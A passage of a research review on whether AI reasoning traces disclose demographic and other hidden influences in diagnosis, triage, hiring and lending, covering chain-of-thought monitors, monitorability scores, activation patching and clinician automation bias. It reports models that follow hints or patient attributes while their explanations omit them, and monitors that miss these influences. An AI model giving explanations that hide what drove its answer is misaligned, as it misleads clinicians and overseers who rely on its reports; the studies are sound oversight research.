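In a variant of the test, the researchers kept the trace's words fixed but let the model reprocess them with the patient's sex visible. The direct effect of sex barely rose, to 8%, which suggests that sex mainly changes which words the model writes rather than how it interprets them afterwards. For the thyroxine query, the direct effect rose to 22%.

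The paper's sample traces for the 61-year-old man show what such a change could look like. His TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. If his thyroid hormone is normal, the diagnosis is compensated hypothyroidism, and if it is low, primary hypothyroidism. With the full case, the model described his thyroid hormone level of 114 as normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. With his sex deleted, it described the same level as "a bit low" and chose primary hypothyroidism. These are single traces, so the difference could be chance, and the model made the same mistake when the researchers deleted his age. But if sex does affect the diagnosis this way, it does so by changing how the model describes the hormone level. A reader would find nothing suspicious in the trace, because the hormone level is a legitimate reason for the diagnosis.

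In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern outside medicine. They gave a model questions with a hint at a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less frequently, a word that often introduces a second thought.

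In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview job applicants whose CVs differed only in the name and email address, using names typical of Black women and white men. Across eight CVs, the kinds of sentences in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions. Some of these sentences described an applicant as overqualified, which made a rejection more likely. The experiment concerns a clearly unfair influence, but it is weaker evidence than the thyroid test because the estimate comes from a statistical model and was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

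The thyroid test is limited to one model and one diagnosis, with 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. The researchers also inserted the attribute just after the model had settled on an answer, when the answer may have been harder to change, so the direct effect could be larger slightly earlier in the trace.

It is also unknown why the model leaves sex out of its reasoning traces. Bürger and colleagues suggest that sex may slightly bias each step, that the model may apply different normal ranges to men and women without writing this down, or that it may reason about sex internally. A doctor who used the right range for a woman might not write that down either.

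### Omission without unfairness

A doctor may legitimately consider sex when diagnosing thyroid disease, so these omissions don't show that the model treated anyone unfairly. The method can't currently detect harmful influences, because it counts only correct answers and only attributes that make them more likely. If stating that a patient was a woman made the model miss her illness, the difference *p*₁₁ − *p*₀₁ would be negative, and the researchers would leave her case out. An auditor could adapt the method by making a particular wrong diagnosis the target answer.

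The tests also delete a patient's sex rather than swap it, so they compare a stated sex with an unstated one, not women with men. Neither medical dataset tests race or insurance, so the results can't be used to estimate how often traces omit them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission as unfaithful reasoning. Nobody can write down everything that affected a decision, and a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps. Bürger and colleagues partly accept this, since they require a trace to cite only the key factors, but they have to assume that an attribute with an effect above 8 points is a key factor. Critics could reply that sex may have changed the diagnosis only in close cases. An auditor would still face the same practical problem, because patients in those cases can receive a different diagnosis and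 the traces do not reveal why.

The method also can't identify which individual traces the patient's sex influenced, even if the researchers use the same random numbers with and without it. Two runs with different random numbers can produce identical traces when the case states the patient's sex, but different answers when it doesn't. Comparing each run with its counterpart that omits sex would classify one of these identical traces as influenced by sex and the other as not.

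### Traces that cite everything

A model could get a perfect monitorability score by citing every attribute as a reason in every trace. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) addresses a related problem, a monitor that reports an influence every time. The paper multiplies the monitorability score by a measure of how rarely the monitor reports an influence when the cue is absent or the model didn't give the cued answer, so such a monitor gets zero.

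Bürger and colleagues decided against such a correction. Their experiment can show that an attribute influenced at least some answers, but not that it had no effect on a particular answer. An attribute may also have pushed the model towards one of the wrong diagnoses, in which case a trace that cites it would be accurate. These limits matter little for scores near zero, because those traces plainly didn't cite everything, but they would matter a great deal if a developer presented a high score as evidence of transparency.

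Developers may soon have such scores to present, because training can raise them. Fu and colleagues trained three small models to describe what had influenced them, using tasks from medicine, law and other fields. One of their methods rewarded a model when its answer followed an added cue and its trace gave the cue as a reason, and penalised it when only one of these was true. This raised Mistral Small 3.2's average score from 46 to 76 out of 100 with one of the monitors, and from 37 to 62 with the stricter lower bound. Both scores include a penalty for false alarms. The cues were added evidence, suggested answers and pressure to deceive or underperform, so it is unclear whether such training would make a model cite a patient's sex. Fu and colleagues also caution that traces with higher scores aren't necessarily more faithful.

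### Larger models

The largest model in the diagnosis experiments has 31 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and leading commercial models are probably much larger. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5. They added an irrelevant detail to a request and checked whether it changed the answer. They then used a monitor based on GPT-5 to judge from the trace whether the detail had played a role.

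In one experiment, the models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book, after a remark about one of the airlines. When the remark was simple, the monitor detected its influence in 12% of the changed choices. The researchers then split the remark into a chain of facts, so that the models had to connect the airline to a contractor that had withheld overtime pay. Detection rose to 51% when the models had to reason to use the remark, as the rationalisation argument predicts, but the monitor still missed about half of the changes. Most models had to reason in writing once the chain reached 6 links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not have to until it reached 15. A stronger model can apparently do more reasoning without writing it down, so fewer of the influences on its choices may have to appear in the trace.

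The study also included medical triage, in which the models rated cases from 1 to 10. Some cases contained a detail that should not have mattered, such as the patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. The monitor detected the influence in 42% of the conditions where such a detail significantly shifted the ratings. When the researchers told the models to focus on the substance of the case, detection fell to 5% of the conditions where a shift remained. Hospitals might well use such an instruction to reduce bias, and Aljohani and colleagues put a similar one in their triage prompt. The monitor had an advantage over any doctor reading a trace, because the researchers had told it which detail to look for.

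## Finding unmentioned influences without relying on the explanation

Reading a trace reveals an influence only if the model wrote it down. Even Duzan and Cooper Stickland's monitor, which was told what to look for, missed more than half of the influences on triage ratings, though most of these were not demographic. An auditor can instead first measure what changes the answers, then check whether the explanations mention it.

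### Proposing attributes and testing pairs

Most audits test attributes that the researchers already suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose them instead. Their procedure needs a large set of cases that each call for a yes-or-no decision:

1. Software sorts the cases into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. A language model reads these 30 cases and lists attributes that might sway a biased decision-maker. It does not see the tested model's answers.
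3. Another model writes two versions of each case for every attribute, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
4. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for other differences. An attribute stays in the test only if at least 75% of its pairs are clean or nearly clean.
5. The tested model answers 200 unaltered cases. If it cites an attribute in more than 30% of them, the researchers drop that attribute, because it isn't hidden.
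6. The tested model answers both versions of 200 cases, then of more cases in each later round. The researchers drop any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the pairs that flip, and any that has almost no chance of reaching significance.
7. The remaining attributes have to pass McNemar's test, with a correction for the number of attributes.

The check for other differences removed 235 of 556 attributes. For example, one pair was supposed to vary only the prestige of an applicant's school, but it also changed the type of degree, from a bachelor's at Harvard to a two-year degree at a community college.

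If *b* pairs flip in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic for McNemar's test is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs flip, 70 in favour of insured patients and 30 against them. The statistic is 16, giving a p-value of about 0.00006. With 100 attributes, the threshold is 0.05/100, or 0.0005, so insurance passes the test. A split of 60 to 40 gives a statistic of 4 and a p-value of about 0.05, far above the threshold. Random flips fall about equally on both sides, so a high noise floor makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

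### Hiring, loans and admissions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks, none of them clinical. The table shows how many of the models had an effect that passed the test but was mostly unmentioned in their traces.

| | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,336 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Favoured women | 5 models | 5 models | 3 models |
| Favoured racial, ethnic or religious minorities | 5 models | 2 models | 4 models |
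| Favoured a language skill or writing style | 1 model | 3 models | none |
| Size of the effects, in percentage points | 2.7–5.1 | 1.5–6.0 | 2.6–6.0 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The published confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 effects include zero, probably because the researchers calculated them as if the two versions came from unrelated applicants.

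Claude Sonnet 4 showed one of the two largest effects, approving loans 6 percentage points more often when the application described a minority applicant. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that this income was inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

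Models cited most of the attributes on the list. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, which the researchers analysed separately, there were 1,926 model-attribute combinations. In 45% of them, the model already cited the attribute routinely when answering the unaltered cases. In another 35%, it cited the attribute in more than 30% of the flipped pairs. In 17%, the attribute had no significant effect, and in the remaining 3%, it had a significant effect that the traces mostly didn't mention.

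This doesn't mean that models cite most of what influences them. Many of the attributes were ordinary reasons, such as income or work experience, and the researchers dropped the cited ones without first establishing that they had an effect. The paper also reports that two related models cited 97% of the loan attributes that had a significant effect (104 of 107 and 96 of 99). The 97% figure is unreliable because 99 is also the number of attributes left after the first citation check for the second model, and in the paper's breakdown, 25 of those had no significant effect.

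Whether a model cites an attribute also depends on the task and the model. Good English raised one model's hiring rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its answers. In loan decisions, good English raised Gemma 3 12B's approval rate by 3.5 points, but the model cited it in only 1% of the flipped pairs. Grok discussed race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted it in the applicant's favour. The procedure found no unmentioned influences for Grok in admissions, but that result does not show whether Grok treated applicants equally.

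A single run can also miss an influence. When the researchers repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times, they found an effect of gender every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. They also planted 40 unstated biases in a larger Gemma model, and the procedure found 34. It missed the other six because the model that checked for mentions of the attribute wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as one.

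### Random flips and the 30% rule

The 30% rule can wrongly count an influence as unmentioned when many of the flips are random. In the loan test on religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. The published p-value implies that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of those applicants and 130 against. If religion had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal, so religion must account for at least 90 or so of the flips, but chance could explain the rest. Traces that cited religion in exactly those 90 pairs would be faithful, but the rule would still count religion as unmentioned because 90 is only about a quarter of the flipped pairs, which is below 30%.

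The citation rate for religion was 12.4%, about half of that minimum. The evidence of omission is much stronger for ethnicity. By the same calculation, ethnicity must account for around 60% of the flips, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of them. Auditors could use this minimum in place of a fixed 30%, much as Bürger and colleagues compare citations with the smallest share of answers that an attribute can have influenced.

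### How the procedure would run on triage cases

A hospital could start with 1,600 of its own emergency notes, sorted by complaint. After reading 30 of them, a model might propose insurance, arrival by ambulance, the need for an interpreter or a remark that the patient seems anxious as possible influences. To test insurance, the two versions of each note could differ only in whether the patient "has private insurance" or "has no insurance". The check on the pairs would have to reject any in which the uninsured patient had also delayed care, as in Zhang's experiment on emergency records.

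The hospital would need a cut-off to turn acuity levels into a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model assigned level 1 or 2. It would also have to test each type of complaint separately, so that opposite effects don't cancel out. Doctors would then decide which influences were legitimate. This is harder in medicine than in lending because many personal details matter clinically.

If 20% of the pairs flip and the corrected significance threshold is 0.001, a test with 1,600 pairs can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 4.6 percentage points. It would probably miss a racial gap in opioid recommendations as small as the one Omar and colleagues measured, which was under 2 points.

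### Copying a patient's gender into another case

Paired cases show that an attribute changed the answer, but not how the model processed that attribute. If researchers can download the model, they can examine its internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run of the model into another. If the output changes, the copied activations carried information that affects it.

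Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, represents a patient's gender and race. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male", copied the activations for "Male" at one middle layer, and inserted them where the model was processing the name of the disease. The copied activations didn't change the patient's gender at their original strength, but when the researchers doubled them, every invented patient was a man. The example printed in the paper otherwise changed little.

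Activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect. They also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries, so the model seems to use much the same representation of gender outside medicine.

Race was harder to locate and change. It affected an early layer and several middle ones, and patching altered the race of invented patients less reliably, even when the researchers patched several neighbouring layers at once.

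Patching also lets researchers assign a race to a patient without writing it in the case. Ahsan and colleagues gave a model 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes about 8 percentage points more often when they patched in "Black" than when they patched in "White". When they removed gendered words from the summaries and patched in gender, it answered yes 3.5 points more often with "Female" than with "Male". In one published answer for a patient patched as Black, the model's stated reasons were her anxiety and her interest in alternative medicine.

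The racial gap measured with patching has an uncertainty of plus or minus 5.8 points over four wordings of the question. The gap was only 4.3 points when the researchers stated the patient's race in the text. Patching may produce a larger effect than ordinary text would, because they doubled the copied activations.

### A feature that responds to both race and cocaine

Patching requires researchers to choose the attribute in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often responds to one recognisable topic, which researchers can identify by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

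Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this technique to two small Gemma 2 models and hospital discharge notes. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to terms such as "African-American" and to some conditions that are more common in Black patients. It also responded to stigmatising details, including cocaine use and imprisonment. The researchers found a similar feature in the larger gpt-oss-20b.

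To see whether the feature affects decisions, the researchers strengthened it while the Gemma models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. When they strengthened a feature for white patients, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger one.

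The prompt required the models to state the patient's race first, and they usually wrote that the patient was Black. They then gave their answer and explained it, but none of the explanations mentioned race. In one, the model cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

The cause of the increase is less clear. The feature also responds to drug use and imprisonment, so strengthening it may have suggested danger directly, as well as through the patient's race. The features for white patients are an imperfect comparison because they were in different layers. The models wrote their explanations after answering, so the experiment does not test reasoning traces.

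### Switching race off

If a feature causes bias, switching it off should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace tried this when the models invented patients and compared it with telling the models to avoid stereotypes. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No correction | Instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
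| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It worked much less well on realistic tasks. The researchers asked the models whether real patient notes showed a risk of each of these conditions, and whether patients in the Q-Pain cases should get pain medicine. They compared the models' probabilities of "yes" and "no" for Black and white versions of the same text. The gap was largest for fibroids, where the odds of "yes" were about 67% higher for Black patients. On Q-Pain, the smaller model's odds of offering medicine were about 19% higher for Black patients, while the larger model's were about 18% lower.

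Switching off every feature related to race (seven in one model and nine in the other) did not change the gap in three of the five tests and barely narrowed it in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly narrowed the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test, the instruction overcorrected, so the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients.

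Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a long clinical note, the model's representation of race is spread out and mixed with medical information. Removing that representation completely could also remove medical facts the model needs.

### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with hiring. They first showed that a simple test can miss a bias. Four open models treated applicants with Black and white names almost equally when given a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt also described a real company, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all the models and prompts, racial and gender gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants and women.

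Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name indicated a different race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o review found no mentions of race or gender in the other models' reasoning.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and an activation's position along it indicates which group the text suggests. While the model reads a résumé, the researchers move every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

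new activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v*·*u* is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group's average is 3 and the other's is −1, then *b* is 1, and every activation moves to position 1 regardless of the applicant's name. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers do this for every token at every layer, and repeat it for gender.

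Gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every reported setting, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a university's alumni group, with historically Black universities on some résumés and mostly white ones on others. Paired résumés alone can't show whether such a gap comes from race or from the university's prestige. If it came from prestige, an edit based on race and derived from unrelated texts would be unlikely to close it, so this result is evidence that race was the cause.

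The edit lowered all four models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, and the other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points. A simpler version of the edit, which removed the position along the direction entirely, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks did not test medical cases, where erasing an attribute could do more harm. In some of Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases, knowing the patient's sex made the correct diagnosis more likely, so a model that could no longer tell men from women might diagnose those patients less accurately.

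### Costs and blind spots

Paired cases work on any model an auditor can query, and they measure the decisions a hospital would receive. The main expense comes from the number of answers needed. Arcuschin and colleagues collected about 2.3 million answers to paired cases and spent roughly $5,000, or $97 for each unmentioned influence they found. For a new set of 1,000 cases and 100 attributes, they estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model.

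Their procedure can find only attributes that a person or model proposes. The results can also go out of date. Young and Matthews point out that most audits reach commercial models through an online service that doesn't identify the exact version. If the company changes the model, the audit may no longer describe the one the hospital is using.

Internal measurements require the model's weights, which most developers of leading commercial models don't publish, so a developer could examine its own model this way but an outside auditor usually can't. Researchers also need specialised hardware and, for the feature method, an autoencoder already trained on that model. These methods let them measure small changes in probability directly, without sampling thousands of answers. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which examines racial and ethnic cues in three open models, notes that researchers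 have rarely applied such tools to demographic bias systematically and across different tasks.

Features are also easy to misread. A public database labels one Gemma feature as references to vehicle maintenance and repairs, but Ahsan and Wallace found that it responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Even a correctly labelled feature may have little effect on decisions, as their realistic tasks showed. An auditor who found race features in a model would still not know whether the model treats patients differently.

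Researchers could use features to decide which paired cases to write. Because the feature that responds to race also responds to imprisonment, they could write pairs of triage cases and add "previously in prison" to one case in each pair, where it has no clinical relevance. They could then check whether the phrase changes the acuity level and whether the explanations cite it.

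## What clinicians notice when they read the explanations

Finding a demographic influence that is missing from a model's explanation takes hundreds of paired cases or access to the model's weights. A clinician on shift has neither but can read the explanation, so people often defend explanations as a safeguard. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This protects patients from demographic bias only if the explanation reveals the influence and the clinician notices it and acts on it.

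### Hints that the explanations leave out

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. In the first experiment, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then deleted one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the deletions changed the answer, so the researchers concluded that the answers depended on few of the steps.

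Like the deletion test by Bolla and colleagues, this test can't distinguish a reason that had no effect on the answer from one whose information also appears elsewhere in the question. In the printed example, the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. They also didn't measure how often the answers change when the same question is repeated.

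Deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected. The paper reports the opposite because it compares the percentage of wrong answers corrected with the percentage of right answers spoiled, though there were far fewer wrong answers than right ones. Deletions corrected 31% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones, but only 8 of its 100 answers were wrong before the deletions. Across all 100 questions, deletions therefore spoiled about 4.6% of answers and corrected about 2.5%. The same calculation for Claude gives a net loss of about 7.5 percentage points, which fits the 8-point drop in the paper's detailed results but not the 1-point drop in its main text.

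The hint experiment is stronger evidence of omission. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to 13–26%. A keyword search found no mention of the hint in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 explanations, but followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

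A hospital note can contain a similar hint. If a nurse writes "probably a migraine" and the model agrees but gives only clinical reasons, a doctor may think the two opinions are independent.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models would favour option B after seeing three examples in which B was correct. The examples barely affected the models' choices, so there was little influence for their explanations to omit.

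### How readers rated the same models

In the last experiment, five physicians and ten lay people rated the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The table shows the average scores, out of 5, next to the results for wrong hints.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
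| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Trustworthiness (lay readers) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Physicians and lay readers both rated the models highly, and they gave Claude nearly the same scores for consistency and trustworthiness as the two models that never mentioned the hint. The physicians did see differences in accuracy and completeness. Lay readers' trust correlated with the physicians' accuracy scores for Gemini (0.47) but not for the other two models.

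However, the readers rated short forum replies, not the explanations from the hint experiment. The models had been instructed to leave unnecessary details out of these replies. The scores therefore show that these models write convincing medical text, not that anyone was misled by a particular unfaithful explanation. The paper treats the physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but consistency and accuracy only make an explanation plausible. No reader could have rated faithfulness from one reply, because that requires knowing how the answer changes when the question does.

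### Chest pain in a white man and a Black woman

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's advice changes how physicians treat different patients. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. The actor was a white man for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half, and both used the same script. The physicians answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. For the first two questions they read a prepared GPT-4 response, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 anything.

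| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Improvement | 18 points | 18 points | under 1 point |

Physicians did better with the Black woman than with the white man, both before and after the advice. Centola and colleagues had found the opposite with the same videos in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (2021). Clinicians in that study initially referred the white man to the emergency department in 22% of responses and the Black woman in 14%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them, or that the bias isn't consistent.

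The trial is good evidence that physicians will change their minds in response to a model's advice. It is weaker evidence that the advice doesn't change demographic gaps, because the trial had 25 physicians per group, used one case, and varied the patient's race and sex together.

The trial also did not test biased advice. The prepared response was the same for both patients, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions did not vary with the patient's stated race or gender, so the physicians had no demographic influence to notice. The trial had no group that received the advice without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations mattered.

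The quality of the advice depended partly on timing. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct triage option, immediate referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department during the study, but by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test. That answer would have reinforced the mistake most of the physicians had made. If a model gave wrong advice like this more often for one group of patients, physicians this willing to follow it could make more wrong decisions for that group too.

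### Bias in plain view

An older trial did use deliberately biased models, though they read X-rays and did not write text. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without help. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps.

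The heatmaps' benefit of 2.3 points was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have offset anywhere from none of the harm to more than half of it. The problem was visible in the heatmaps. The University of Michigan describes one that highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density reveals a patient's age. The result may not carry over to written explanations, because a sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would be easier to understand.

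Readers can also miss bias that appears in the text. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), Google's Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model, repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged it, although their task was to look for bias. Most also missed the bias in answers that recommended an outdated kidney formula that adjusts for race.

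The same study asked raters to compare answers to two questions that differed in a detail such as the patient's race. For question pairs written by hand, physicians reported bias in 12.7% and equity experts in 18.3%. Raters typically reported bias less often when they compared the answers side by side than when they judged each answer separately and the researchers counted every pair with at least one answer rated as biased.

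An indirect cue is even harder to recognise. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 lay people judge loan applications with the help of a model biased against women. The explanations were charts calculated directly from the model, so they faithfully showed how much each detail had contributed to the prediction. When the charts listed gender, participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When the bias worked through attendance at a women's college, the charts did not significantly change how fair participants thought the model was.

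In both versions, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who did not, perhaps because a reason made the prediction easier to accept. In the college version, participants with charts approved more women after the researchers told them that the model was biased and which colleges were linked to women. The researchers had identified the bias by comparing the model's predictions for ten applicants and had taken the college links from its training data, so a single applicant's chart could not have shown either.

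### One patient and one explanation

Clinicians could not solve the whole problem by reading the explanations better, because a demographic effect appears only when someone compares the model's answers for matched patients. A clinician sees one patient and one explanation, with no record of what the model would have answered if the patient had been white, male or insured.

If an explanation omits a demographic attribute, even a careful reader can't tell from it whether the attribute affected the recommendation. A nurse who knew everything about gallbladder disease could judge whether acuity level 4 was safe for the uninsured man with pain under his ribs, but not whether his lack of insurance had made the model more likely to assign that level.

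A clinician would need to see hundreds of patients to detect the pattern reliably. Wong found a gap of 11.4 percentage points between Gemini's emergency referral rates for poorer and richer ZIP codes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance threshold, a doctor would need to record every recommendation for about 250 patients from each kind of area, all with the same symptoms. The doctor would also have to separate the effect of the ZIP code from differences in age, illness and history. A hospital could do this analysis with its records, or run the paired cases through the model directly.

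### Rejecting advice with poor reasons

Defenders of explanations can reply that clinicians need only reject recommendations whose stated reasons are clinically poor, whether or not bias caused them. A doctor could have rejected ChatGPT Health's advice on the asthma attack for that reason, without knowing how the tool treats different groups. A single reader can also catch a stereotype in the text. Purkayastha and colleagues point out that a model may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain even when its answer stays the same.

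This reply is right about clear errors. If level 4 is unsafe for the man with pain under his ribs, a nurse who rejects it every time will protect him and also remove the gap between insured and uninsured patients. But if the nurse would accept either level 3 or level 4, the whole gap remains. Demographic details seem to matter most in these borderline cases, where clinical review is least able to catch their effects.

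Clinicians also often fail to reject bad advice, although the reply assumes that they reliably do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

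Experience reduces clinicians' deference to wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. None of the studies the review found directly tested whether a language model's fluent text makes people defer more.

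The most favourable evidence for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, while GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got little or no explanation.

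Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and spot errors. The table, which shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, only partly supports this.

| GPT-4's output | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
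| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists copied far fewer errors when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw the list, but no fewer than when they saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Faulty reasoning did not stop them from choosing a correct diagnosis, though some may have reached it on their own. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the trial is weak evidence of how well radiologists catch errors in general.

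A warning from outside the model can help physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But the traffic light rates the advice for one patient at a time. If level 3 and level 4 are both defensible for the man with pain under his ribs, it could show green for either, even if the model's choice between them depended on his insurance.
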